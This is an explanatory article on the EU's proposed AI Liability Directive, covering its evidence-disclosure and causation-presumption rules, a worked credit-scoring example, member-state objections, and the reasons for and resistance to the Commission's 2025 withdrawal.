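# The European Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

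## What would the AI Liability Directive have changed for someone harmed by AI?

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law meant to help people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) win compensation in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 28 September 2022. On 11 February 2025, it announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement, as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported. It made the announcement in its work programme, a yearly list of the proposals it plans to make and the pending ones it plans to withdraw. The Commission approved the legal withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

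The Commission drafts EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must then agree on one text. Parliament never adopted a position on this proposal. Even an agreed directive would not have helped anyone immediately, because member states would first have had to write its rules into national law, with two years to do so. A regulation, by contrast, applies directly.

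### Why fault is hard to prove

National law in the EU generally lets an injured person sue whoever caused the damage through fault. Under this fault-based liability, the claimant has to prove that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused damage. Many countries apply strict liability to risks such as cars and animals, so the person responsible for the risk has to pay for the damage even if they were careful.

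AI makes the fault-based claim harder because the system sits between the human act and the damage. A developer chooses training data, the system produces an output, and the output does harm. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the European Commission wrote that a claimant may find it excessively difficult, if not impossible, to prove that a particular input led to a particular output. She cannot see inside the system, and she may not know whom to sue because several firms may have designed, trained, supplied and run it. She also has to pay experts before she knows whether she has a case.

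Philipp Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, gave an example of how hard it is to prove causation. A bank's face recognition software wrongly identifies a customer as a robber, and the bank freezes her accounts. Even if she proves that women appear in only a quarter of the training images, the developer can still answer that a system trained on balanced images also makes mistakes, and might have made this one.

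The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets safety and transparency duties for AI and fines for breaking them. It requires firms to keep technical records on high-risk AI systems, which are those put to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. But it does not give an injured person compensation or a right to see those records.

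### A milder text than Parliament had asked for

Parliament had wanted much more. In October 2020 it called for a regulation on AI liability and attached a complete draft, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote the resolution, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, and Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Such a resolution is only a request for the Commission to propose a law.

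Under Voss's draft, operators of high-risk AI would have faced strict liability. "Operator" meant whoever controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it, and in some cases also the firm that continuously supplies its data and technical support. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing due diligence or arguing that the system had acted autonomously, but force majeure would have excused them. The draft required them to carry insurance and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. For all other AI, liability would have remained fault-based, but the operator would have had to prove that it had taken care.

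The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which a court takes as true until the other side disproves them, and called them the "least interventionist tool". The barrister Lucy McCormick (2022), in *New EU liability rules on AI*, called them a "comparatively mild tool". The Commission declined to reverse the burden of proof, fearing that higher liability risks would hamper innovation. In its public consultation, which received 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the deadline for national laws.

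Unlike Parliament's draft, the proposal had no caps on compensation and covered any damage that national law compensates, which in some countries includes discrimination or an affront to personal dignity.

### The evidence: Article 3

Under Articles 1 and 2, the directive would have applied only to fault-based claims outside contract, for damage caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Heirs and insurers could have sued in the injured person's place, and Article 6 would have allowed collective actions. Member states could have kept or passed rules more favourable to claimants.

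Article 3 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence, but only about high-risk AI systems. A person could have sought a disclosure order before suing anybody, which matters when she does not yet know who is at fault. She would first have had to request the evidence from the provider, who develops the system and places it on the market, or the deployer, who uses it professionally, and be refused. (The 2022 text used "user". The Commission changed this to "deployer" in a July 2024 update, which the Council of the European Union circulated.) She would then have had to give the court enough facts and evidence to support the plausibility of a claim for damages.

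A court could have ordered disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set relevant to one alleged breach of the AI Act. It would have considered trade secrets, but their presence alone would not have prevented disclosure. The court could have limited how many people could read the documents or attend the hearing. It could also have ordered a firm to preserve evidence, and could have ordered firms outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence once the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

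Under Article 3(5), if a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. The presumption would not have applied if the defendant had only refused a request from the claimant before any court was involved.

### The causal link: Article 4

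Under Article 4, the court would have presumed only the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove the damage and that the output caused it. They would also have had to prove the fault, unless the court presumed it under Article 3.

Three conditions applied to every claim:

1. The claimant has shown, or the court has presumed, a breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
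2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant has shown that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The European Commission gave two examples of breaches to illustrate the second condition. If a duty of care restricts a system to a certain area, running it outside that area may well have influenced what it did there. Failing to register the system with an authority would not have influenced what it did.

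Further conditions depended on the defendant and the system.

| Whom or what the claim concerns | What else the presumption required |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | The breach concerns one of five AI Act duties: data quality; transparency; design for human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; corrective action |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The claimant can rely on a failure to follow the instructions for use or to monitor or suspend the system, or on the use of irrelevant input data; breaches of other duties of care may also count |
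| Any AI system that is not high-risk | The court considers it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the causal link |
| A private person using AI | That person materially interfered with how the system operated, or failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to |

In high-risk cases, the court could not have applied the presumption if the defendant demonstrated that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. Any defendant could also have rebutted the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

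### A refused loan, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed decorator wins a €30,000 contract to refurbish a small hotel and applies for a loan to buy materials. Her bank uses a scoring system that a software company trained on faulty data, in which many self-employed people's irregular earnings appear as missed payments. The system gives her a low score, the bank's software automatically refuses the loan, and the hotel hires somebody else. Her loss is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property.

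Without the directive, the decorator begins by asking the bank and the software company why she scored badly. Both decline to open their records. Whether a court will make them depends on the country, and courts have differed. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. If the decorator does get the records, she needs an expert to find the fault in the data. She must then prove that this fault, rather than her existing debts or a thin credit history, produced the low score. She must also prove that the score led the bank to refuse her credit and that this refusal lost her the job. She could recover at most €30,000, minus what the work would have cost her, so a sensible person may well give up after the first refusal to disclose the records.

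Under the directive, those letters become useful because, once the companies have turned her down, she can ask a court for a disclosure order before suing. Article 3 applies because credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use. She shows the judge her clean payment record, the refusal and the hotel's contract. If the judge finds a claim plausible, the software company has to produce the relevant part of its documentation on the training data, perhaps under restrictions on who may read it.

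Suppose the software company has obeyed the disclosure order and she sues it. Her expert finds the misrecorded payments, and she argues that the company breached the AI Act's data quality rules. If the company instead defies a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court presumes the breach, and the company has to disprove it.

Article 4 would then let the court presume that the misread earnings lowered the self-employed applicant's score, because they are reasonably likely to have done so. The company could run her application through a corrected model, and if she still failed, it would have a good rebuttal.

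The decorator would still have to prove that the low score led to the refusal, which is simple where the bank's software decides alone, and that the refusal cost her the contract, which is harder if another lender might have lent to her. National law would still decide whether she could recover pure economic loss and how to calculate it. She would also have to persuade the court that the data quality rules are directly intended to protect loan applicants from losing business, which a judge might well doubt. A claim against the bank would need a different fault, such as ignoring the instructions for use, because the bank did not train the system.

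The directive might have given the decorator nothing if a bank officer had instead read the score, glanced at the file and signed the refusal. In recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the European Commission wrote that there was no need to cover damage caused by a human assessment where the AI system had only provided information or advice. Read literally, this takes away both the disclosure order and the presumption. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is true of the officer's signature, but the decorator still cannot find out why the score was low. The Commission nevertheless kept the recital in its 2024 update.

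Frattone objected that officials may rely heavily on such a score without examining it. She also saw a way round the recital. By analogy with the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling on credit scoring, a claimant could argue that a human assessment does not "cause" the harm when an AI recommendation has substantially shaped that assessment. A court might have agreed, but the claimant would have had to pay to litigate the point.

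### Criticism of the design

Hacker called the Commission's approach "half-hearted". His main complaint was that the proposal made causation easier to prove but left claimants to prove fault in most cases. They would still have needed expensive experts to establish a breach of the AI Act, and would have had to pay for the analysis before knowing whether it was worth the money. The disclosed documents would not have helped a layperson much either, because firms write them for engineers and regulators.

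Hacker also doubted the plausibility test. EU anti-discrimination law has a comparable threshold, and gathering enough evidence to meet it often overwhelms claimants. He would have required only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, except where the person asking was a competitor who might be after trade secrets. He also found a gap in Article 3. It covered evidence at a firm's "disposal", so a company that had never kept the records the AI Act required might have had nothing to hand over. Hacker wanted the disclosure duty to extend to records that a firm is legally obliged to have.

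His sharpest point concerned human oversight. Article 4 listed failures of oversight among the faults that could trigger the presumption, but the presumption covered only the link between the fault and the system's output. Human reviewers check an output after the system has produced it, so a defendant could easily rebut the presumption by showing that the output would have been the same with or without a check. This is more a drafting error than a policy choice, and a rule presuming that the missing check caused the damage would have fixed it.

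Even Hacker did not want strict liability for cases like the decorator's. He reserved it for high-risk systems that should not cause harm when they work properly, such as autonomous vehicles or medical AI. Credit-scoring systems disadvantage some applicants by design, so for those he proposed rebuttable presumptions of both fault and causation. A presumption of fault would have helped the decorator more than anything in Article 4.

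Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* that victims must know an algorithm has harmed them before they can sue, and someone who receives a standard rejection letter may not know this. They thought the draft would reduce the differences between national laws without reducing legal uncertainty. Frattone similarly argued on Verfassungsblog that the terms "plausibility" and "excessive difficulty" were vague enough for courts in different countries to apply them differently. The proposal also left open what counts as fault, or as a foreseeable accident, when AI is involved. A note of the Council of the European Union (2024) shows that member-state governments found Article 4 complex.

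The Commission answered the charge of timidity by arguing that countries define fault and damage differently, and that rules confined to evidence and proof could fit into 27 legal systems without rewriting them. Frattone partly agreed, noting that the procedural focus limited the danger of over-regulation. The law firm Freshfields instead warned in *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that the new information rights and presumptions could tilt the balance firmly in claimants' favour, although it too noted that national rules would settle other matters likely to decide a case. That warning seems too strong for the decorator, given how much she would still have had to prove. Her main gain would have been the early disclosure order, because without the records she has no case to which a presumption could apply.

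The directive's restraint also had a drawback for companies, which would still have needed advice on each country's liability law. Frattone concluded that the directive would have done more for victims than for businesses.

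## Why did the Commission withdraw the proposal?

The Commission's official reason was "no foreseeable agreement". Journalists and academics have suggested that it also gave in to pressure from the United States, whose vice president attacked European AI regulation on the day of the announcement, or that it had decided to regulate business less. Governments did have serious objections to the directive, though only one asked in writing to stop the talks. The Commission's later statements point to deregulation, while almost the only evidence for American pressure is the timing.

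### A slow start

Lawmakers suspended work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Waiting made sense because the proposal took its definition of a high-risk system, and many of the duties in Article 4, from the AI Act, whose text was still changing. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* noted that the Act was formally signed only on 13 June 2024.

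By then the proposal had already met resistance from national governments. National officials discussed it in a Council working group on 17 May 2024, and France later wrote that most member states there had "major reservations about continuing negotiations". France shared those reservations, so it may have overstated how common they were. Sweden, which was also sceptical, wrote more cautiously that it and several other governments had raised objections, including about whether the law was needed. Both statements appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of governments' written comments.

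The Commission carried on with the proposal and sent governments three papers on 24 July 2024. One was the updated text, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It still warned that without EU action victims and companies would face 27 different liability regimes, and still estimated that the directive would add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value because companies would better understand their potential liability. In *Updated AI liability proposal sent to EU legislators, with some significant changes*, Luca Bertuzzi (2024) of the news service MLex reported that new wording might significantly expand the liability of those who put risky AI applications into operation. The Austrian government found only minimal changes in the same text.

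A second paper, the European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024), explained what the directive would add to the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and now covers software. In the Commission's example, a street-cleaning robot hits a pushchair and hurts the child. The parents can sue the manufacturer under product liability law. To sue the cleaning company instead, they have to prove fault under national law, which the AI Liability Directive would have helped them do. If the robot instead damages a small firm's car, the firm cannot sue under product liability law, because only natural persons can.

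The third paper, the European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), listed duties that lawmakers had added to the AI Act since 2022. They included training staff to understand AI, assigning competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and testing the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission asked whether each duty protected individuals directly enough to belong in Article 4, but took no position on any of them. This left governments that already doubted the proposal with more open questions.

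Parliament's research service then proposed a much broader law in a study published on 19 September 2024. The Legal Affairs Committee, which was in charge of the proposal in Parliament, had requested the study. It proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. It also recommended replacing the directive with a software liability regulation, which would have avoided 27 national versions. The study made some governments more nervous. Denmark cited it as a reason not to go beyond a rebuttable presumption, arguing that a law covering all software would push even makers of low-risk systems to pay for high-risk safeguards. Latvia cited it in favour of considering strict liability.

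### What 14 governments wrote

Hungary chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024, under a six-month rotation among governments. On 26 September it asked the other governments about the proposal's two main articles, and on 17 October the Council circulated 14 replies. Thirteen countries, including Germany and Spain, had no reply in the collection.

| Government | Disclosure of evidence (Article 3) | Presumed causal link (Article 4) |
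|---|---|---|
| Austria | Prefers a right to information outside court procedure | Accepts a presumption; opinion at home divided on the details |
| Belgium | A problem, because Belgian law has no "potential claimant" | Too complicated, and covers too little of the causal chain |
| Croatia | Seems reasonable | Accepts it |
| Czechia | Reasonable to ask the defendant first | Simplify considerably |
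| Denmark | High-risk systems only | Go no further than a rebuttable presumption |
| Finland | Strongly opposes orders before a lawsuit | Very difficult to understand |
| France | French law already does most of this | Too imprecise and complex |
| Italy | Hard to reconcile with Italian law | Keep it, on conditions |
| Latvia | Claimants should always try the defendant first | Consider strict liability |
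| Lithuania | Orders before a lawsuit go further than necessary | Keep it, with fewer conditions |
| Netherlands | Too detailed; leave judges more discretion | Supports the tool, but wants it wider and simpler |
| Poland | Asking the defendant first may be too hard for victims | "Excessively difficult" is too vague a test |
| Portugal | Describes its national rules | No comments |
| Sweden | Sees no need | Remove it |

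Only France asked the others not to resume negotiations. It argued that its courts can already order a party to produce evidence, even before a trial, and can presume a causal link. It wanted new laws only for clearly identified problems and did not see one here. Yet in its detailed comments, France also complained that the text left out importers and the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

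Czechia objected that nobody yet had any experience with such cases. It also feared that a special fault rule for AI would draw attention away from Czech strict liability rules that are better for victims. Finland had seen no sign that its ordinary procedures were failing people harmed by AI. These points were reasonable in 2024, but a lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the law works, because the Commission had argued that the difficulty of proof would deter people from suing.

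Several governments found the proposal too weak. Belgium thought it too complicated for the little that victims would gain, and repeated Philipp Hacker's warning that firms could escape it by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's output. It also asked why someone harmed by a low-risk system should get less help than someone harmed by a high-risk one. The Netherlands said that Article 4 would *increase* the burden of proof for Dutch claimants. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed. The claimant would have to prove that the software was to blame before Article 4's presumption could help her.

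Austria saw a possible problem with the exception for claimants who could reasonably get enough evidence themselves. It asked whether a company that obeyed a disclosure order would thereby escape the presumption, which was unclear from the text.

The replies show that governments were deadlocked because they wanted conflicting changes. At least six could accept a rebuttable presumption in some form, and only Sweden asked to delete it, because Swedish judges weigh evidence freely. Denmark wanted to confine the directive to high-risk systems, while Belgium objected to favouring victims of those systems. The Netherlands wanted the presumption to extend all the way from the fault to the damage, while Italy would keep it only if it did not become strict liability in practice.

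The early disclosure order, which would have helped the refused loan applicant most, met firmer resistance. Finland would not support Article 3 if it included the order. Lithuania thought the order interfered too much with national procedure, and Italy feared unfounded claims. Sweden and France thought their own rules sufficient, so people there stood to gain less from it than people in Belgium or Austria, where the law generally offers nothing similar. The Commission based its case for an EU law on these differences between national laws, but they also meant that the countries where the order would have changed most would have had to accept a measure foreign to their procedure.

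### A simpler draft and a hostile meeting

Hungary tried to answer the complaints about complexity with a new version of Article 4, which it circulated on 25 October in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024). The draft dropped the separate rules for high-risk and other systems, the list of AI Act duties, the requirement that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and Austria's puzzling exception. The presumption would have applied once a claimant proved fault, but she would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

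The paper did not persuade the sceptics. The day before it appeared, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* that the directive's future hung "by a thread". *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that when officials met on 11 November, a large share of countries saw no added value in the directive, and France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to stop it. Some governments asked whether to wait until overlapping laws applied. In their written comments a month earlier, Italy and Denmark had only asked for changes, so either their positions had hardened or they spoke more frankly at the meeting.

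The best evidence for the Commission's official reason is that France, Italy and Denmark doubted the need for any law, so a shorter Article 4 could not have satisfied them. This is not proof, because the three countries could not have blocked the directive alone. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The Council had also held only preliminary discussions and had never voted.

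### January 2025

When Poland took over the chair of the Council in January 2025, continuing work on the directive was one of its priorities, according to Stieffatre's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus*. Parliament was also starting work. Axel Voss, who had written Parliament's 2020 resolution, was the rapporteur, the member who leads its work on a proposal. On 21 January his assistant Kai Zenner published a timetable. A six-week consultation would open on 3 February, Voss would present his draft report on 4 June, and Parliament would vote in early 2026.

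It was far from certain that Voss would find a majority. In his draft of the Internal Market Committee's advisory opinion, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski called the directive "premature and unnecessary". He wanted to see the full effect of the revised Product Liability Directive first. At the committee's debate on 28 January, the German liberal Svenja Hahn said that many stakeholders she had met wanted the Commission to withdraw the proposal, because they knew of no case that existing law failed to cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Voss defended it too, but said that if it could not create added value for businesses, consumers or member states, "we will consider dropping it".

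The Commission had reason to be pessimistic about both institutions, but it was predicting the outcome of negotiations that had not begun, about a year before Parliament expected to vote on its position.

### 11 February 2025

In a speech at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy held in Paris on 10 and 11 February, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation" in Europe and called for rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", eWeek reported. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also told the summit of a push to "cut red tape", according to Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive*.

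The Commission adopted its work programme on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, according to a briefing by Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). It presented the programme to Parliament the next day, which explains why some reports date the withdrawal to the day after the speech. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the withdrawal "a surprise move".

The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annex to its work programme, lists the directive as number 32 of 37 planned withdrawals. After giving the official reason, the Commission wrote that it would consider whether to make a new proposal or choose "another type of approach". It used the same words for a 2023 proposal on patents essential to technical standards. In a footnote, it said it intended to withdraw everything on the list within six months.

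The Commission called 15 of the 37 proposals on the list obsolete and gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason for withdrawing the other 22, including the AI Liability Directive. It added that seven of those 22 were blocked, among them a 2008 proposal for a directive on equal treatment. For the ePrivacy Regulation, a 2017 proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications, it wrote that it expected no agreement between Parliament and the Council and that the text was out of date. It wrote nothing about the state of talks on AI liability. The Commission had kept the equal treatment proposal open for more than 16 years, but gave up on the AI Liability Directive after less than two and a half. Deadlock can explain why the directive was easy to drop, but not why the Commission gave up on it so quickly.

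### American pressure

The timing made the American explanation attractive. Datta and Hartmann (2025) wrote for the news site Euractiv under the headline "Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation". The news did follow the speech, but "after" also suggests that the speech caused the withdrawal.

The governments had objected well before Vance's speech. France opposed further talks in May 2024, six months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* warned that the timing could make the Commission appear to be following the American line, but suggested that it had not simply reacted to Vance. Cristina Frattone similarly wrote on Verfassungsblog that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's future "did not look so bright before the summit".

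Officials are unlikely to have drawn up a list of 37 withdrawals in response to Vance's speech, though they could have added the directive at short notice. The Commission also would not have needed the speech to know what the new US administration thought of European technology rules. American influence is therefore possible, but no public document from the negotiations shows it, and the Commission had enough reasons of its own to withdraw the proposal.

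### The turn to simplification

On the Friday after the announcement, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the *Financial Times* a reason unrelated to deadlock. She said the Commission was dropping the proposal in order to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* and Dataconomy both presented the interview as a denial of American pressure. The denial is weak evidence, since a commissioner would be unlikely to admit to such pressure. Her stated reason is more informative, because it supports the deregulatory explanation in the Commission's own words.

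It is a poor description of the directive, though. According to Austria's comments, the Commission had told governments that the directive was not meant to create new obligations for providers or deployers. Companies would have faced a greater risk of losing in court, and courts could sometimes have ordered them to hand over records, but the AI Act already required them to keep many of those records. The Commission had also told governments seven months earlier that the directive would reduce companies' legal costs. In her reported remarks, Virkkunen did not say that the Commission had changed its mind about that estimate.

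In April 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee asked the EU tech commissioner to explain the withdrawal, and she gave two further reasons (Kroet, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). The first was that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each country would have implemented it differently. This criticism was fair, but it applied equally when the Commission chose a directive in 2022. It also supports proposing a regulation instead, as Parliament's research service had recommended.

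Her other reason was that the EU had to "fully implement the AI Act before we propose new rules" and simplify its existing digital laws before adding to them. Złotowski and some governments had made a similar argument for waiting. But Parliament and the Council could have waited without the Commission withdrawing the proposal, as they had while negotiating the AI Act. After the withdrawal, any later attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

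The work programme is partly consistent with the view that the Commission withdrew the proposal to reduce regulation. It contained several simplification initiatives, and the Commission promoted it with the promise of a "bolder, simpler, faster" Union. But the 37 withdrawals are weaker evidence of deregulation than they may appear, because many only cleared away obsolete proposals. One of these concerned data on ships' fuel consumption, and the EU had already put its contents into another law.

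The most likely explanation is that the Commission's new enthusiasm for simplifying regulation motivated it to drop the directive before Parliament had taken a position, and the Council's resistance gave it a respectable reason to do so. This is an inference from the Commission's later statements, because it has not published an account of how it chose the directive for withdrawal.

The EU's later actions strengthen the deregulatory explanation. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to amendments that simplify parts of the AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). These are largely the duties whose breach would have triggered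 the presumption in the directive's Article 4. On Virkkunen's reasoning, new liability rules would therefore have to wait until at least August 2028. The Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026, when members of Parliament called for the directive's revival (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026).

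## Who fought the withdrawal, and why did they fail?

The withdrawal announced in February was not final, and the directive's supporters had about five months to persuade the Commission to reverse it. They included Axel Voss, the centre-left, Green and left-wing groups in Parliament, and consumer and digital rights organisations. To save the proposal, they needed both Parliament and the Council to commit to working on it, and neither did. Voss's own party turned against the directive, and several of its defenders wanted a rather different law.

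### The case for keeping it

Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", Kroet reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*. He said it would create legal uncertainty and leave AI liability to a "patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", which would suffocate European start-ups and benefit only Big Tech. Unlike large companies, start-ups usually cannot pay for legal advice in every country where they sell. Voss also pointed out that the directive, unlike the AI Act, would have applied only once an AI system had caused harm.

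His adviser Kai Zenner developed the point about small firms in a June 2025 article published by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, arguing that large technology companies pass liability risk down to the smaller firms that use their systems. He wanted to ban unfair contract terms and make everyone responsible for the harm share the cost of compensation. He accepted that companies would probably need insurance. These are reasonable ideas for protecting small firms, but the 2022 proposal contained none of them.

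Voss had supported the directive less firmly before the withdrawal. In December 2024 he told the Legal Affairs Committee that it should become a regulation, and in January 2025 he said he would consider dropping it if it added no value. He seems to have opposed the withdrawal more to keep the chance of rewriting the proposal than to save the existing text.

In BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), sent to Virkkunen and the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, on 7 April 2025, six civil society groups criticised the withdrawal but did not ask the Commission to keep the proposal, which they thought "could be improved". The signatories were BEUC (which represents consumer organisations across Europe), ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla. They asked the Commission to start preparing new rules immediately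 and to include liability without fault, which the directive did not.

The signatories gave two examples of people who could not realistically prove their case: a consumer who faces discrimination from an insurance company's AI, and a welfare claimant who loses benefits because of a risk assessment system. They added, correctly, that the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, or allow claims against a bank, insurer or public body that uses somebody else's system. But the withdrawn directive might not have helped the welfare claimant either if an official had made the final decision, because of the exception in recital 15.

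### The case for dropping it

Technology companies argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered the problem. The lobby group CCIA Europe called the withdrawal "a positive and welcome development" (Coulter, 2025, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*).

The most detailed case came from Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, which called for a withdrawal in January 2025, before the Commission announced one. It made three main objections:

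- **Overlap.** Product liability law now covers software and AI, so the EU should wait to see its effects. Victims might not know whether to sue over a defective product or over somebody's fault.
- **Cost.** The test for disclosing evidence was so vague that it could encourage unfounded claims, especially alongside the EU's rules on collective actions and the growth of litigation funding. Insurers might then raise premiums or refuse cover.
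- **Lack of evidence.** Nobody had shown that future AI claims would mostly concern damage outside product liability law, so it was disproportionate to change national court procedure for them.

The objection that the directive overlapped with product liability law is the weakest. Victims can already choose between a product liability claim and a fault-based claim, and the directive would only have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Sometimes a fault-based claim is the only one available, as it was against the cleaning company in the Commission's robot example.

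The cost objection is more plausible, since a right to see a company's records before suing could lead to some speculative requests, even with Article 3's limits on disclosure. Insurance Europe also had its own concerns, because the Commission had promised to review the case for compulsory insurance later. The federation thought AI systems were too varied, and data on their risks too scarce, for insurers to offer it.

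The objection about evidence is the hardest to answer. Even Cristina Frattone, who thought the directive worthwhile, acknowledged on Verfassungsblog that critics had faulted it for lacking a solid scientific and empirical basis. Lawsuits may be scarce because claims are hard to prove, but that does not show how many victims there are.

In Parliament, opponents of the directive mostly wanted to wait. Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat like Voss, said lawmakers should concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again in two years. Jorge Martín Frías, a Spanish member of the right-wing Patriots group, objected more broadly and blamed Europe's lag in innovation on its habit of regulating, Agence Europe reported.

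### Would the directive have replaced 27 regimes?

Voss and the civil society groups said that a common EU law would reduce the differences between national laws. Virkkunen replied that the directive itself would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

Because the directive left fault and damage to national law, a software company selling in ten countries would still have needed to know ten liability laws. Insurance Europe argued that, for the same reason, claimants would still have had a reason to choose the country with the most favourable law. Frattone thought victims had more at stake than businesses, whereas Voss emphasised start-ups.

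Voss was partly right, because the directive would have set a common minimum for access to companies' records and so made victims' chances more equal. It would not have given companies a single set of rules. A regulation that also defined fault and damage would have served companies better, but it would have met even more resistance. Insurance Europe warned that governments had already defended their control of liability law in the negotiations on product liability.

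### From February to May 2025

On 12 February Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the work programme, told reporters that the list of withdrawals was an invitation to debate. He said Parliament and the Council could persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they committed to extensive work on it over the next year. He had "serious doubt" that the listed proposals would otherwise progress.

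The offer was less generous than it sounds, because the Council had shown little interest in the directive. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) also reported that the directive was added to the list "at the eleventh hour" after pressure from Virkkunen. If so, that is further evidence for the deregulatory explanation of the withdrawal, and the supporters who appealed to Virkkunen that spring were appealing to the commissioner who had pushed for the withdrawal.

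Parliament's first response looked encouraging for the directive's supporters. On 18 February the coordinators of the Internal Market Committee, who represent the political groups in planning its work, voted to continue with the directive. Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* described a divided committee. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, called the withdrawal "disappointing" in remarks a colleague delivered for him, and said pressure was coming from "global allies" as well as industry. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said the proposal was meant to protect people and small firms, and "not to bully companies".

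Within a week, the directive had lost the support of the European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group. The EPP's leadership asked its members to oppose the proposal because it clashed with the group's "simplification" agenda, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI companies see EU's Liability Directive losing support among EU lawmakers*. Voss was leading Parliament's work on the directive, although his own group now opposed it.

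The Council did not help either. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* (2025) reported in late February that the working group of national officials had no plans to discuss the withdrawal. On 18 March a Commission official told the Internal Market Committee that the Commission would decide by August whether to scrap the directive, after hearing the official views of Parliament and the member states. The working group had still not discussed the withdrawal, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025).

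On 9 April the Legal Affairs Committee questioned Virkkunen at length about the withdrawal (Agence Europe, *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*).

Voss and Benifei also wrote to her, McGrath and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They warned that without common rules the law could fragment and people harmed by AI could have weaker protection, according to MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025). Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported that they proposed updating the directive as part of the package to simplify digital laws that the Commission planned for the end of the year. This cleverly presented liability rules as simplification, but the Commission withdrew the directive before the package was due.

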